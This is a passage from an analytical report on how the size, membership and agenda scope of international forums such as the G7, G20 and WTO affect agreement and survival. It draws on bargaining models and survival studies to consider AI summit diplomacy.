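In this model, the number of members matters only because a larger group is more likely to contain a very reluctant member. If preferences fall at random between 0 and 10, the lowest of n preferences averages 10/(n + 1). The average ceiling is twice that, or 2.5 for seven members, 0.95 for 20 and 0.22 for 88. The ceiling falls more between seven and 20 members than between 20 and 88. A forum that picks its members for their similar views, as the G7 did, avoids much of this decline.

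Some governments want a text weaker than the status quo. A member at −1 would accept texts between −2 and 0, where 0 is the status quo, so the sherpas cannot find a stronger text that every member will accept. They can drop the subject, as France did with climate change at Evian, or record the disagreement, as Germany did in Hamburg. They might also win the member's consent with a concession on another subject.

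An opt-in declaration removes the ceiling. If the host proposes a text at 10 to the same eight governments, the five at 5 or above sign it. A text at 6 gets seven signatures, and a text at 2 gets all eight. The host can choose between a strong text that only some governments sign and a weak one that they all sign.

That choice depends on which governments are missing, but a count of signatures gives each government equal weight. If the leading AI companies are based in the country at 1, a text at 10 that its government doesn't sign may change less than a text at 2 that it does. The model also simplifies the decision to sign. The other governments will publish the text anyway, so a government is choosing only whether to be listed as a signatory, and its reputation at home and abroad may matter more than the wording.

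### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) develops a general version of this reasoning for national politics. It defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The American president, House and Senate are veto players, and so are the parties in a coalition government. In a forum that decides by consensus, every member is a veto player.

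Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move further apart. It also becomes harder when each veto player is internally united, because a divided one has some people inside it who can be won over. The Bonn bargain of 1978 depended on such divisions.

*Veto Players*, the book that Tsebelis (2002) built on this article, adds the role of the agenda setter, a veto player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer and so picks the outcome it likes best among those they would accept. With the seven members above, a host at 9 would propose a text at 6, and a host at 3 would propose one at 3. Once the member at 1 has joined, both hosts would propose 2. A change of host therefore affects the text less as the members' views spread out. Summit hosts can rarely make a final offer, but they come close to it on the last night, when the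 alternative is no agreement.

Tsebelis does not regard a large number of veto players as a defect, since it makes laws hard to pass but equally hard to repeal, which benefits anyone who favors the existing ones. At summits, it makes agreements hard to reach but does little to preserve them. A law stays in force until someone repeals it, while sherpas negotiate a new communiqué every year, and if they fail, the default is no statement. China's acceptance of the phrase about unfair trade practices in Hamburg did nothing to preserve the phrase in Port Moresby.

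Governments sometimes accept agreements that, under a strict reading of the theory, they should block. König and Finke (2007) examined the draft constitution of the European Union, which all 25 member governments signed, although those of Britain, Denmark and Sweden opposed its reforms. These three evidently still had a chance to stop it after signing, as many countries had yet to ratify the treaty. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

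### When a commitment costs something

In the line model, a government loses only when the text is stronger or weaker than it wants. Many problems also involve actions that burden one country but benefit every country. If a government makes its AI companies delay a dangerous product, its own economy bears the cost, while the whole world is safer.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups supply too little of such shared benefits. Each member receives only a small part of what its own effort produces, and the others hardly notice if it stops contributing. In a small group, the others notice and can stop contributing too. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, called Olson's argument convincing but noted that nobody had proved it. He then proved it with a game simple enough to solve by hand.

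In the version used here, a country that acts bears a cost c, and every country, including the one that acts, gains b. Because c is larger than b, no country acts alone. Countries may sign an agreement, and the signatories decide together, so they act whenever doing so benefits them as a group. Barrett assumes they always keep to the agreement. In this example, there are ten countries, b is 1 and c is 3.5.

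| Signatories, if all of them act | Gain of each signatory | Gain of each country outside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | None outside |

With three signatories, each would lose by acting, so they do nothing. With four, each gains half a unit, and none wants to leave because the other three would then stop acting and it would gain nothing.

A fifth signatory, by contrast, does better by leaving. Inside the agreement it gains 1.5. If it leaves, the other four still find it worthwhile to act, so it gains 4 without acting. The same is true of a sixth member or a tenth, since leaving always saves 3.5 and gives up only 1. The agreement therefore settles at four members, the smallest whole number greater than c/b. (If c/b is a whole number, that many members would only break even, so the agreement needs one more.) The ten countries gain 26 units in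 total, instead of the 65 they could have gained.

A threat by all ten governments to stop acting if one left would be hard to believe. After one departure, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by continuing to act, and nothing by stopping. They would be tempted to forgive the defector, and a government thinking of leaving would know that. The larger the group, the more its members lose by punishing one defector.

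In Barrett's formula, a higher cost makes the stable agreement larger but leaves less to gain from it. If c is 149 and there are 150 countries, all of them sign and each gains one unit. What counts as a "small" group therefore depends on the problem, since the limit for full cooperation can be below three countries or as high as 200. Barrett concludes that cooperation between nearly all countries should be most common where they gain least from it.

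This result fits what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom said about shallow treaties, but they were worried about governments that sign and then cheat. In Barrett's model, signatories never cheat, yet most countries still stay outside, because states are expected under international law to keep their agreements but are not obliged to make any.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that industrial countries gained so much from a ban that they would have wanted one even if they had acted alone. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. Neither the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in 1997, nor a summit declaration on AI includes such a penalty.

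Barrett's game assumes that all countries are identical, which does not fit AI well. If the United States and China account for most of the risk and most of the cost of reducing it, signatures from dozens of other governments do little to solve the problem. But two countries can always sustain full cooperation in the game, provided that both gain when both act. A costly agreement on AI may therefore depend on far fewer countries than attend a summit.

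Governments may also cooperate more readily when they know where a dangerous threshold lies. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that treaties can easily keep countries from crossing a catastrophic threshold if everyone knows where it is and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, but cooperation usually collapses when the threshold's location is uncertain. With AI, nobody can say at what level of ability such a threshold would lie.

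There is also a theoretical case for weak agreements. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews the standard climate model, in which each country chooses how much to contribute and at most three countries join an agreement. Harstad then lets the members bargain less ambitiously. Let w be the weight that each member's contribution gives to the other members' interests, where 1 is full weight. The largest stable group has 1 + 2/w members, which is three when w is 1 and 21 when w is 0.1. Each member's effort is proportional to w(m − 1), where m is the number of members, and this equals 2 in both cases. The less ambitious agreement therefore has seven times as many members, and each makes the same effort as a member of the smaller group.

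Lowering ambition stops helping when there are no more countries to recruit. At w = 0.01 the formula allows 201 members, more than there are states to join, so any further drop in ambition only reduces what each member does. Harstad uses the argument to explain why governments moved from Kyoto, where 37 countries had binding targets, to the Paris Agreement, where 195 parties set their own. The argument supports Paris better than it supports most summit declarations, because a text that requires nothing has a w of zero and produces no effort however many governments sign it.

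### Starting with a few countries

One way to make agreement easier is to invite fewer governments. Falkner (2015) writes that doubts about the United Nations climate talks led a growing number of analysts to favor "minilateralism", meaning negotiation in small groups. David Victor wanted agreements built around the core interests of a few countries, and Anthony Brenton proposed a group of "Climate Great Powers". Moisés Naím proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect. Allen and Yuen (2026) credited small ad hoc groups with speed, flexibility and a stronger sense of common purpose, at a time when rivalry between great powers has made large formal institutions harder to use.

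The G7 and the G20, the two big general-purpose forums, offer a rough test of the argument. The G7 produced a general text without recorded dissent at six of its ten summits from 2017 to 2026, while the G20 did so at three of nine from 2017 to 2025. The smaller forum did better, as the argument predicts, but its members are also more alike, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of members from that of the spread of their views. The same American government made agreement harder in both forums, as the line model predicts when a single member moves far from the rest.

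Small groups leave out governments whose help they may need, a drawback that is not visible in their communiqués. The G7 members could agree among themselves in 2008 but could not stabilize the world economy. A small group of democracies could likewise write a strong text on AI that had no effect in China.

Small groups can also work inside large ones. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, pointed out that the institutions founded after 1945 set fairly low barriers to entry. He argued that they coped with their size because a few great powers did much of the bargaining among themselves. In the tariff rounds of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, the largest traders usually settled the main terms and the other members then shared in the cuts. This reduces the number of governments negotiating without reducing the number that benefit, but it offers little help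 when the leading powers disagree.

Another approach is to admit members in sequence. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that organizations which start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those which start large. In their model, members vote on a single policy for everyone. If eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, all join at once and decide by simple majority, the sixth state gets the policy it wants. If only the first five join, the more cooperative third state gets its preferred policy instead. The founders can then admit other states as they become more willing to cooperate.

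Under consensus, the order in which members join also matters. Suppose the four members at 6, 7, 8 and 9 on the earlier line form a club and adopt a text at 10. A government at 5 can join later by accepting that text, and a reluctant newcomer cannot weaken it without the founders' consent. If all seven had negotiated together, the ceiling would have been 6.

Careful admission works best for treaties, whose text stays in force. At a summit, a newcomer helps write the next declaration and can immediately ask for a weaker one. Careful admission also doesn't protect a forum against members who change their minds later, as the G7 found with Russia.

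### Different obligations for different members

All these remedies assume that more members must mean a shallower agreement. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this to a further assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If two states are willing to cut pollution sharply and a third is not, the first two gain nothing by weakening their own commitments to include the third. They can promise large cuts themselves and ask the third for a small one, leaving all three better off.

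In Gilligan's numerical example, a treaty with more members also produces deeper cuts. Five states pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty. If it includes all five states, the proposer emits about 0.51, three others emit 0.11 each and the reluctant fifth emits 1.34, so the total falls to about 2.2. If the treaty leaves out the fifth state, that state still emits 2. The others then have less to gain from the bargain and make smaller cuts overall, so the total falls only to about 3.5.

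The fifth state in this example still has a reason to free ride, because it would do better outside a treaty between the other four. It signs because Gilligan's rules require every invited state to agree before any treaty takes effect, so refusing would only prolong the negotiations. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. In Barrett's model, countries can stay out while the rest go ahead, which is closer to what happens after most real refusals. Gilligan shows that diversity alone need not make an agreement shallow, but he does not show that a large agreement will hold together when members can leave.

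The historical cases fit the argument fairly well. The GATT's founders invited many states and admitted very protectionist ones such as India, because each member could keep its own tariffs. By contrast, European governments argued about who should join the single currency, because its members would share one money supply. As Gilligan notes, some agreements exist to get every member to adopt the same policy, and in those a reluctant member does hold back the rest. A common technical standard for testing AI systems would be an agreement of this type.

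Tailored obligations take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A single deal gives some states more than they needed to comply, while separate deals take much more negotiating. If every country made a separate agreement with each of the others, seven countries would need 21 agreements and 88 countries would need 3,828. Letting each government write its own pledge avoids that work, but a government can then pledge what it was going to do anyway.

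Later research has further narrowed the supposed trade-off between depth and participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea too simple, because depth has several components, such as how specific the obligations are, and these need not all affect participation in the same way. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off in a group of states' first trade agreement, when their preferences differ most, but not in follow-up agreements.

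An agreement's breadth may affect how long it lasts as well as how deep it is. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad agreements are shallower and expire sooner than narrow ones. But an agreement that expires can leave behind a forum that negotiates the next one, and international organizations with more members have tended to last longer.

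Most summit declarations have all signatories agree to the same wording, so they are among the agreements that a reluctant member can weaken most. A host could instead ask for a short common text and attach a list of each government's promises. Reluctant governments would promise little, but they would no longer limit what the others could promise.

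## How covering one issue or many changes a negotiation

A divided group can reach agreement by letting governments promise different amounts on the same subject. If the agenda covers more than one subject, governments can also trade promises across subjects. But extra subjects bring more people and more disputes into the talks, which can hurt the forum.

### What a narrow agenda saves

A text that covers farming, data and steel involves at least three ministries, each with its own industry to protect. The ministries have to settle their differences before the sherpa can offer anything abroad, and any of them can shrink what Putnam called the win-set, the range of international agreements that could win approval at home. A forum on one subject usually involves fewer ministries. The same specialists also tend to meet year after year, so they share data and vocabulary and can tell when a technical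 objection is really political.

A long agenda burdens small governments most. The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets trade rules for its 166 members. *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) reports that in 2002 WTO negotiators resolved to hold only one meeting at a time where possible, out of concern for small delegations. In October 2026 several such delegations complained that there were too many meetings on WTO reform alone, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

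A few promises are also easier to check than many, and even the researchers in Toronto score only a sample of the G7's promises. But a short text can still be too vague to check.

Limiting a negotiation to one subject gives governments fewer openings to raise unrelated grievances, although it can't keep out a crisis as serious as Russia's annexation of Crimea.

### What a second issue makes possible

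When interests conflict over a single issue, the winners may have nothing to offer the losers. Suppose country A exports software and country B exports food. Issue 1 is a proposal to open B's market to software, and issue 2 is a proposal to open A's market to food. The numbers are each government's gain or loss compared with no agreement.

| Proposal | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
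| Issue 2 alone | −2 | +5 | A refuses |
| Both issues | +3 | +3 | Both accept |
| Both issues and an unrelated dispute | +3 | −1 | B refuses |

The package works because each government gains more from the concession it receives than it loses from the one it makes. If A lost 6 instead of 2 by opening its food market, it would end up at −1 and refuse the package.

In the last row, A's parliament insists that the text also criticize B's conduct in a border conflict, which lowers B's gain by 4. The package now fails, including two concessions unrelated to the border. A would still come out 3 ahead and could rescue the deal by giving B something worth 2, but A's leader might struggle to explain at home why they are rewarding a country that deserves criticism. Allowing several issues into the negotiation let the governments trade software for food, but it also let A's parliament add the border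 conflict.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) analyzes how adding or removing issues changes the range of deals that every side would accept. Either move can create or enlarge that range, or shrink or destroy it. Sometimes the change benefits only the stronger side. For example, if A threatens B with a tariff that would make B lose 4 unless B accepts issue 1, B does better to accept and lose 2. A then gains 5 without conceding anything on food. Sebenius added that unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues can upset these calculations.

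Linking issues can help enforce a deal as well as reach it. Once both markets are open, B would like to close its market to software again while still selling food to A, which would raise its gain from 3 to 5. A can respond by shutting out B's food, reducing B's gain to zero. But this link also means that a dispute over software can end the trade in food.

### Do divided groups need wider agendas?

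*The Rational Design of International Institutions*, a 2001 paper by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, proposed that governments choose the scope of their institutions with these advantages in mind. It conjectured that institutions cover more issues as their members become more numerous and more diverse, a generalization from rational-choice theory that the paper did not formally derive. Similar countries can often settle an issue by all adopting the same policy, but countries that want different things need something to exchange. This is why agreements on the environment often offer poorer countries help with development and technology.

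They also expected agreements to cover more issues when an agreement mainly benefits some members and burdens others, and when members are strongly tempted to cheat. In their example of enforcement, the American government may resist pressure at home for a tariff on European wine because Europe would retaliate against American beef.

This reasoning counts against the idea that narrow forums suit divided groups. In the earlier example of a text's strength, the member that preferred a strength of 1 kept the group from agreeing on anything stronger than 2. A text at 6 is five steps from that member's preference, while the status quo is one step away, so accepting 6 would leave it four steps worse off. A concession on another subject worth more than four steps to that member would win its consent and raise the limit to 6.

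But the conjecture does not predict that a divided group with a wide agenda will succeed. Koremenos and colleagues wrote that diversity sometimes produces conflict, and that linking issues is only a way to use those differences. Each new issue also makes bargaining harder and gives some member another chance to block the deal until it gets a larger share. Rational governments should therefore stop adding issues when the drawbacks of the next one would outweigh its benefits.

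Eight case studies published alongside the conjectures were the first to test them. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, reported that nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. Those figures cover every aspect of design, including membership and voting, and there is much less evidence on scope. None of the eight studies tested whether scope widens with the number and diversity of members.

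Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's study of environmental agreements strongly supported the other two conjectures about scope. When factories upstream pollute a river, their government has no reason to join an agreement that would only punish it. The countries downstream can offer it payment instead, which adds a second issue to the negotiation. In John Richards's study of airlines, governments regulated every way in which airlines compete, and then had no need to link aviation to other issues. The editors counted this as qualified evidence against the conjecture, but admitted that one could read it either way, depending on whether aviation is one issue or several.

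Existing organizations give the conjecture only mixed support. *The basic set up* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) describes a tension between scale and community in all international organizations. The United Nations fits the conjecture, since it combines a wide scope with a diverse membership. But nearly every state belongs to the Universal Postal Union, which deals with mail, and the European Union covers issues from farming to foreign policy with 27 fairly similar members. Governments that differ greatly may need trades between issues more than similar ones do, but they may also trust each other less to carry them out.

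### The single undertaking in world trade

The WTO is the best test of both arguments because its members have tried wide packages and separate deals. Before 1995 they negotiated under the GATT in long rounds. The Tokyo Round (1973–79) produced codes that each country could join or ignore. Many negotiators thought this had split the trading system and let some countries benefit from rules they had not accepted.

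The next round, the Uruguay Round, ran from 1986 to 1994 and ended in a single undertaking, which meant that no government could sign only the parts it liked. The WTO sums up the principle as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Developing countries accepted rules on intellectual property and investment that many of them did not want, and in return rich countries agreed to limit their protection against imports of textiles and tropical products. Wolfe notes that the package made it hard for any government to judge the result by one element. According to *The Transformation of World Trade* (Pauwelyn, 2005), all but two of the more than thirty resulting agreements bind every member.

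The deal was a remarkable success in depth, since many countries had to change their laws. It was also partly an exercise of power by the United States and the European Community, which dominated the agenda and used the size of their markets to close the deal. Many developing countries later concluded that they had given more than they received, and their demands for redress slowed the start of another round.

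The Doha Round of trade talks began in 2001 with about twenty subjects and the rule that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Farm trade was the hardest subject. Rich countries wanted access for their industrial goods and services in return for cutting farm protection, but developing countries thought this asked too much of them. Some governments would not move on services until they saw progress on agriculture, and others insisted on the reverse. Members also refused to let anyone else decide whether the package was balanced. *The conduct of the Doha Round* (2013) records that a deal seemed close more than once. After a ministerial meeting in 2011, members began to take up parts of the agenda separately, and in 2013 they completed an agreement on customs procedures.

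The Uruguay Round succeeded and the Doha Round failed, but both used the single undertaking, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. Membership had also grown, from 123 participants in the Uruguay Round to 151 in the Doha Round by 2008, and China and other large developing economies had more power to refuse. Separate talks did no better on the hardest subjects. Wolfe points out that negotiations on agriculture and services began on their own in 2000 and made no progress. Agreements on telecommunications, financial services and information technology did succeed outside a round in the 1990s, but they largely completed work left over from the Uruguay Round.

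Those successes may even have made the Doha Round harder. Wolfe suggests that companies and governments that already had what they wanted on telecommunications or finance no longer pressed for a larger deal. In the earlier example, if A could get what it wanted on issue 1 through a separate agreement with other countries, it would have less reason to open its food market to B. Each separate deal can use up a concession that a later package would have needed.

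### Agreements among willing members

WTO members have since turned increasingly to plurilateral agreements, which only some of them join. By March 2026, when trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, one such agreement covered electronic commerce and another aimed to make foreign investment easier. Since 1998 all members had also kept a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and films sent online. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States first sought a permanent extension and then a long one, while Brazil would accept only about two years. They could not agree, and the moratorium lapsed.

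WTO ministers failed to agree on how long to extend a moratorium, even though the question was very narrow. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) describes the moratorium as almost the only substantive decision ministers faced, which left them little to trade for it. Yet according to IISD, the dispute also blocked progress on other major subjects. The conference thus suffered from linking issues without gaining much from it. Cameroon later complained that most ministers had left before the decisions, as they had at the previous three conferences. This is a particular problem for package deals, because the officials who stay may lack the authority to make a concession in one field for a gain in another.

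According to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026), 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade went ahead anyway, agreeing to apply the electronic commerce agreement provisionally and promising not to impose the duties on one another. A group that large can achieve much of what it wants without the rest. India and the United States are among those questioning the agreement's status in the WTO, and in October the United States objected even to the WTO's head acting as the official keeper of the text.

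The investment agreement had 129 participants, and Junio reports that 165 of the WTO's 166 members were willing to let it into the organization's rules. India refused. It said it objected in principle to adding agreements that only some members have joined, and it wanted to discuss safeguards first. In September it circulated principles for such safeguards, but Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) warns that a decision could take even longer if members treat them as part of general WTO reform. Members have discussed that reform since 2022 without narrowing their differences.

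Willing members can avoid the package as long as they stay outside the common rules. If they want the whole organization to recognize their agreement, every other member regains a veto and may ask for something in return.

### Whether AI is one issue

All this assumes that issues can be counted, but Koremenos and colleagues observed that they do not come already defined. In their example, the law of the sea negotiations, governments could not settle who controlled coastal waters without also dealing with fishing and the coastal environment. Other subjects in the same talks had little in common beyond the slogan "common heritage of mankind". This suggests asking, of any two AI questions, whether governments have to settle them together for either answer to work, or whether they merely share a name.

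Some AI issues are hard to negotiate separately. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker exploit them, and the same chips can run hospital systems and weapons. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), a university in a poor country and a criminal group can both use the model without paying the developer. A rule on publishing weights therefore affects both economic development and security. Developers can also respond to a limit on one activity by doing more of another, much as airlines forbidden to compete on fares may compete on meals and seats. A limit on the computing power used to train models would encourage developers to spend more on running the models afterward, so an effective agreement might have to cover both.

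Copyright is less closely tied to security. Whether a developer must pay novelists for training on their books affects its costs and perhaps where it trains, but has little effect on whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon. Labor is even easier to separate from security, because a government can retrain workers or raise unemployment benefits without any other country's consent, even if foreign AI systems caused the job losses. In trade, controls on chip exports are part of the security problem, but customs duties on digital services mostly are not.

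AI is better described as a core of connected issues with others around it than as a single issue. A forum on AI may involve as many ministries as a general-purpose one, and its agenda can expand a long way without leaving the subject, as the AI summits' agenda has. A negotiation would need a much smaller subject, such as common tests for dangerous abilities in advanced AI, to gain the advantages of narrow scope.

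Covering many issues gives negotiators something to trade. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing power or access to models to countries that accept common safety rules. This should be easiest with countries that pose no military threat to the supplier. Between rivals, advanced chips may be the concession that one side values most and that would hurt the other most to make, just as A lost 6 by opening its food market.

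A forum that dealt only with safety tests could rely on a small group of specialists, but would have little to offer a government with no AI industry and more urgent uses for its money. Adding access to computing power could win that government over, but would also bring in disputes about export controls. Adding copyright and labor would involve more ministries without improving the tests, and would be worthwhile only if some government cared enough about those issues to make concessions on safety in return.

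## Which international organizations survive: the statistical evidence

Political scientists have compiled records of several hundred international organizations, spanning two centuries, to find out which kinds last. Nearly all are formal intergovernmental organizations, unlike the AI summits, but they offer far more evidence on durability than a handful of summits can.

### How to measure a lifespan

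In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that the organizations that had died did so at an average age of 23, but warned that this is not an average lifespan because it leaves out every organization that is still alive. Suppose one organization died at the age of 10 and two others are still running at 50. The average age at death is 10, although the other two have already lasted five times as long.

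Survival analysis takes into account organizations that still exist. It estimates the hazard rate, the chance that an organization that has survived so far will die in the next year. In the example, the three organizations existed for a combined 110 years and one died, so the hazard rate averaged about 0.9 percent a year. The two survivors contributed 100 of those years and no deaths. Statisticians call such cases censored because their end dates are not yet known. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, included surviving organizations in this way in a sample of 150 organizations and found a median survival time of about 65 years.

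The main studies all use the Cox proportional hazards model, which compares organizations of the same age and estimates how much a feature, such as a technical mandate, multiplies the hazard when the other recorded features are equal. This multiplier is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means half the risk, and 2 means double. The studies publish the logarithms of these ratios, so a coefficient of −0.032 per member means that ten extra members multiply the hazard by e^(10 × −0.032), or about 0.73.

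### How organizations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data cover 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist. About half of those 218 ended within twenty years of their founding, and 47 ended within ten. Those 47 are only about 8 percent of all 561 organizations, each of which was founded at least ten years before 2015.

Organizations died in five ways. Successors replaced 61, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Members formally dissolved another 58, including the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Forty-eight fell into disuse, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni assumed of any organization inactive for ten years. Forty merged with other organizations or became part of them, and only four reached an expiry date in their founding treaties.

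Nearly half of the deaths were therefore replacements or mergers, after which governments often went on cooperating in a new body. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni therefore ran the analysis twice, first with all deaths and then with only those that left no successor. The table shows some of the results, converted to hazard ratios. A dagger marks an estimate that would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the feature made no difference.

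| Feature | Compared with | All deaths | Deaths without a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more members | Ten fewer members | 0.73† | 0.64† |
| Technical or scientific mandate | Economic mandate | 0.60† | 0.47† |
| Social mandate | Economic mandate | 0.73 | 0.51† |
| Security mandate | Economic mandate | 1.30 | 1.79† |
| General-purpose mandate | Economic mandate | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Medium scope | Broad scope | 0.44 | 0.90 |
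| Narrow scope | Broad scope | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| European membership | Global membership | 7.2† | 2.3 |
| Membership restricted by geography | Membership open to all states | 0.05† | 0.10† |

Technical organizations tend to survive. Three that set common rules for telegraphs, mail, and weights and measures were founded in 1865, 1874 and 1875, and all still exist. Governments need such services whoever their allies are, and the work rarely changes the balance of power. When a technical organization does end, a successor often takes over its work. Security organizations are more likely to lose their purpose altogether when alliances change, and their risk of ending without a successor is almost four times that of technical organizations.

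Taken alone, the ratio of 7.2 for Europe overstates the risk to European organizations, because most regional bodies also restrict membership by geography, which has a ratio of 0.05. Multiplying the two gives about 0.37, so a restricted European body would have a lower risk than an open global one with the same number of members. The actual death rate was higher for regional organizations (41 percent) than for global ones (28 percent), but much of that difference seems to come from global bodies having more members.

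### Whether members keep an organization alive

Organizations may be large because they survived, rather than the reverse. Governments join organizations that work and leave those that don't, and an old organization has had more time to recruit. Fourteen organizations that survived both world wars and still exist averaged 18 members in 1914 and 125 by 2015. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured each organization's size when it ended or, for survivors, around 2015, so the results partly reflect growth that came from surviving.

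Measuring size before a crisis avoids this problem. The organizations that survived the First World War had 14 members on average in 1914, compared with seven for those that died. Survivors of the relatively calm years from 1968 to 1978 had started with 28 members, and those that died had started with eight. The gap was much smaller for the Second World War, at 23 members to 20. These comparisons suggest size may help, but a subject that many governments care about could both attract members and keep an organization going. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of membership size in their smaller sample.

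A large membership could plausibly protect an organization even if it makes agreement harder. If one region suffers a war or a recession, members elsewhere still need the organization and can pay for it. The differences between members that weaken the texts they negotiate may therefore help the organization survive.

### War, age and central authority

International organizations have died at higher rates in periods when power shifted quickly between states. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) puts the death rate per decade at 35 percent of existing organizations in 1914–23, 27 percent in 1939–49 and 18 percent in 1989–98, after the Cold War. The rate was 8 percent in the calmer period of 1968–78 and 6 percent in the ten years after that.

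War was most dangerous for organizations that dealt with political subjects. Between 1939 and 1949, 38 percent of non-technical organizations died, compared with 16 percent of technical ones. But during the Great Depression, technical bodies died slightly more often than others, perhaps because they ran out of money.

The article also argues that young organizations are especially vulnerable in turbulent times because governments have not yet adapted their own practices to them. This was true in 1939–49, when 55 percent of organizations under ten years old died, about twice the overall rate. But in 1914–23 young organizations died at the same rate as the rest, and in 1989–98 they died at a lower rate (10 percent against 18). Young organizations seem to be at greater risk in general, but the figures don't show that upheaval always increases that risk.

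The article's abstract also lists a lack of central structure as a cause of death, but the evidence for this is weak. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni scored organizations from 0 to 3 for whether they could settle disputes, monitor members and enforce rules. Organizations that died in 1939–49 scored slightly higher than the survivors (0.6 against 0.4), while those that died in 1968–78 scored slightly lower. The article concludes that central structure did not significantly reduce deaths in either period.

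The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, shows how an organization can survive the loss of its main task. Seven countries founded it in 1930, chiefly to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. When the payments stopped in 1932, the bank concentrated on its other statutory task, promoting cooperation between central banks. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation because its wartime business had helped Germany, but European central bankers lobbied to keep it. The bank also earned its own income, so it could keep working without money from governments at war with one another.

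### Broad and narrow mandates

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concluded in 2018 that organizations covering many subjects last longer than those covering a single subject. A 2020 article seems to contradict this. In a review of earlier research, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites that article for the claim that broad mandates make death more likely.

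The 2020 article does not support that claim. It predicted that narrow organizations would die more often, but found no clear difference in the two periods it examined closely. Organizations that survived 1939–49 covered 1.96 policy areas on average, and those that died covered 1.89. In 1968–78 the figures were 1.30 and 1.44. A note in the article maintains that breadth helps survival over the full two centuries, and suggests that general-purpose organizations did badly in the 1940s because their work was often political.

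The 2018 result is also weaker than its author's summary suggests. In the table of hazard ratios, a general-purpose mandate lowers the risk of death compared with an economic one, but broad scope raises it compared with medium scope. Both estimates apply to general-purpose organizations, because they nearly always have broad scope. The next table combines the two estimates, and also combines the corresponding ones from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who count replaced organizations as survivors.

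| Risk for a broad, general-purpose organization compared with | 2018 estimates, all deaths | 2018 estimates, deaths without a successor | 2024 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow economic organization | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| A narrow technical organization | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

These combined figures are rough because several of the underlying estimates are uncertain. General-purpose organizations have a lower risk of death than narrow economic ones in every column. How they compare with narrow technical ones depends on the data and on whether a replacement counts as a death. Debre and Dijkstra also found that organizations with a single task became more vulnerable as they aged, but the effect was significant in only one of their seven models.

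The evidence therefore favors the 2018 finding over the later citation, but only moderately. None of these studies shows that covering one subject in itself makes an organization last longer, and which subject it covers seems to matter more.

### Secretariats and survival

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organization's design affects its survival. Of the 150 organizations in their sample, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had become part of another body. Having a secretariat with more than 50 permanent staff cut the risk of death to about a quarter in the model that covers the whole period, and to about a ninth in the one that starts in 1945.

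Secretariat officials have jobs to protect, and they can find new tasks, broker compromises or look for other donors when a government stops paying. Only four organizations in the sample with large secretariats ceased to exist. Three of them, including the League of Nations and Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organization), did so after the Second World War, German rearmament or the end of the Cold War.

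This effect may be overstated. Governments pay for big secretariats in organizations they already value, so staff numbers may reflect support that would have kept the organization alive anyway. Missing data may also exaggerate the effect. Exact staff figures existed for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of those without figures had failed. Where reference books gave no sign of a sizable staff, Debre and Dijkstra classed the secretariat as small, so some organizations may count as small because they died early and left few records.

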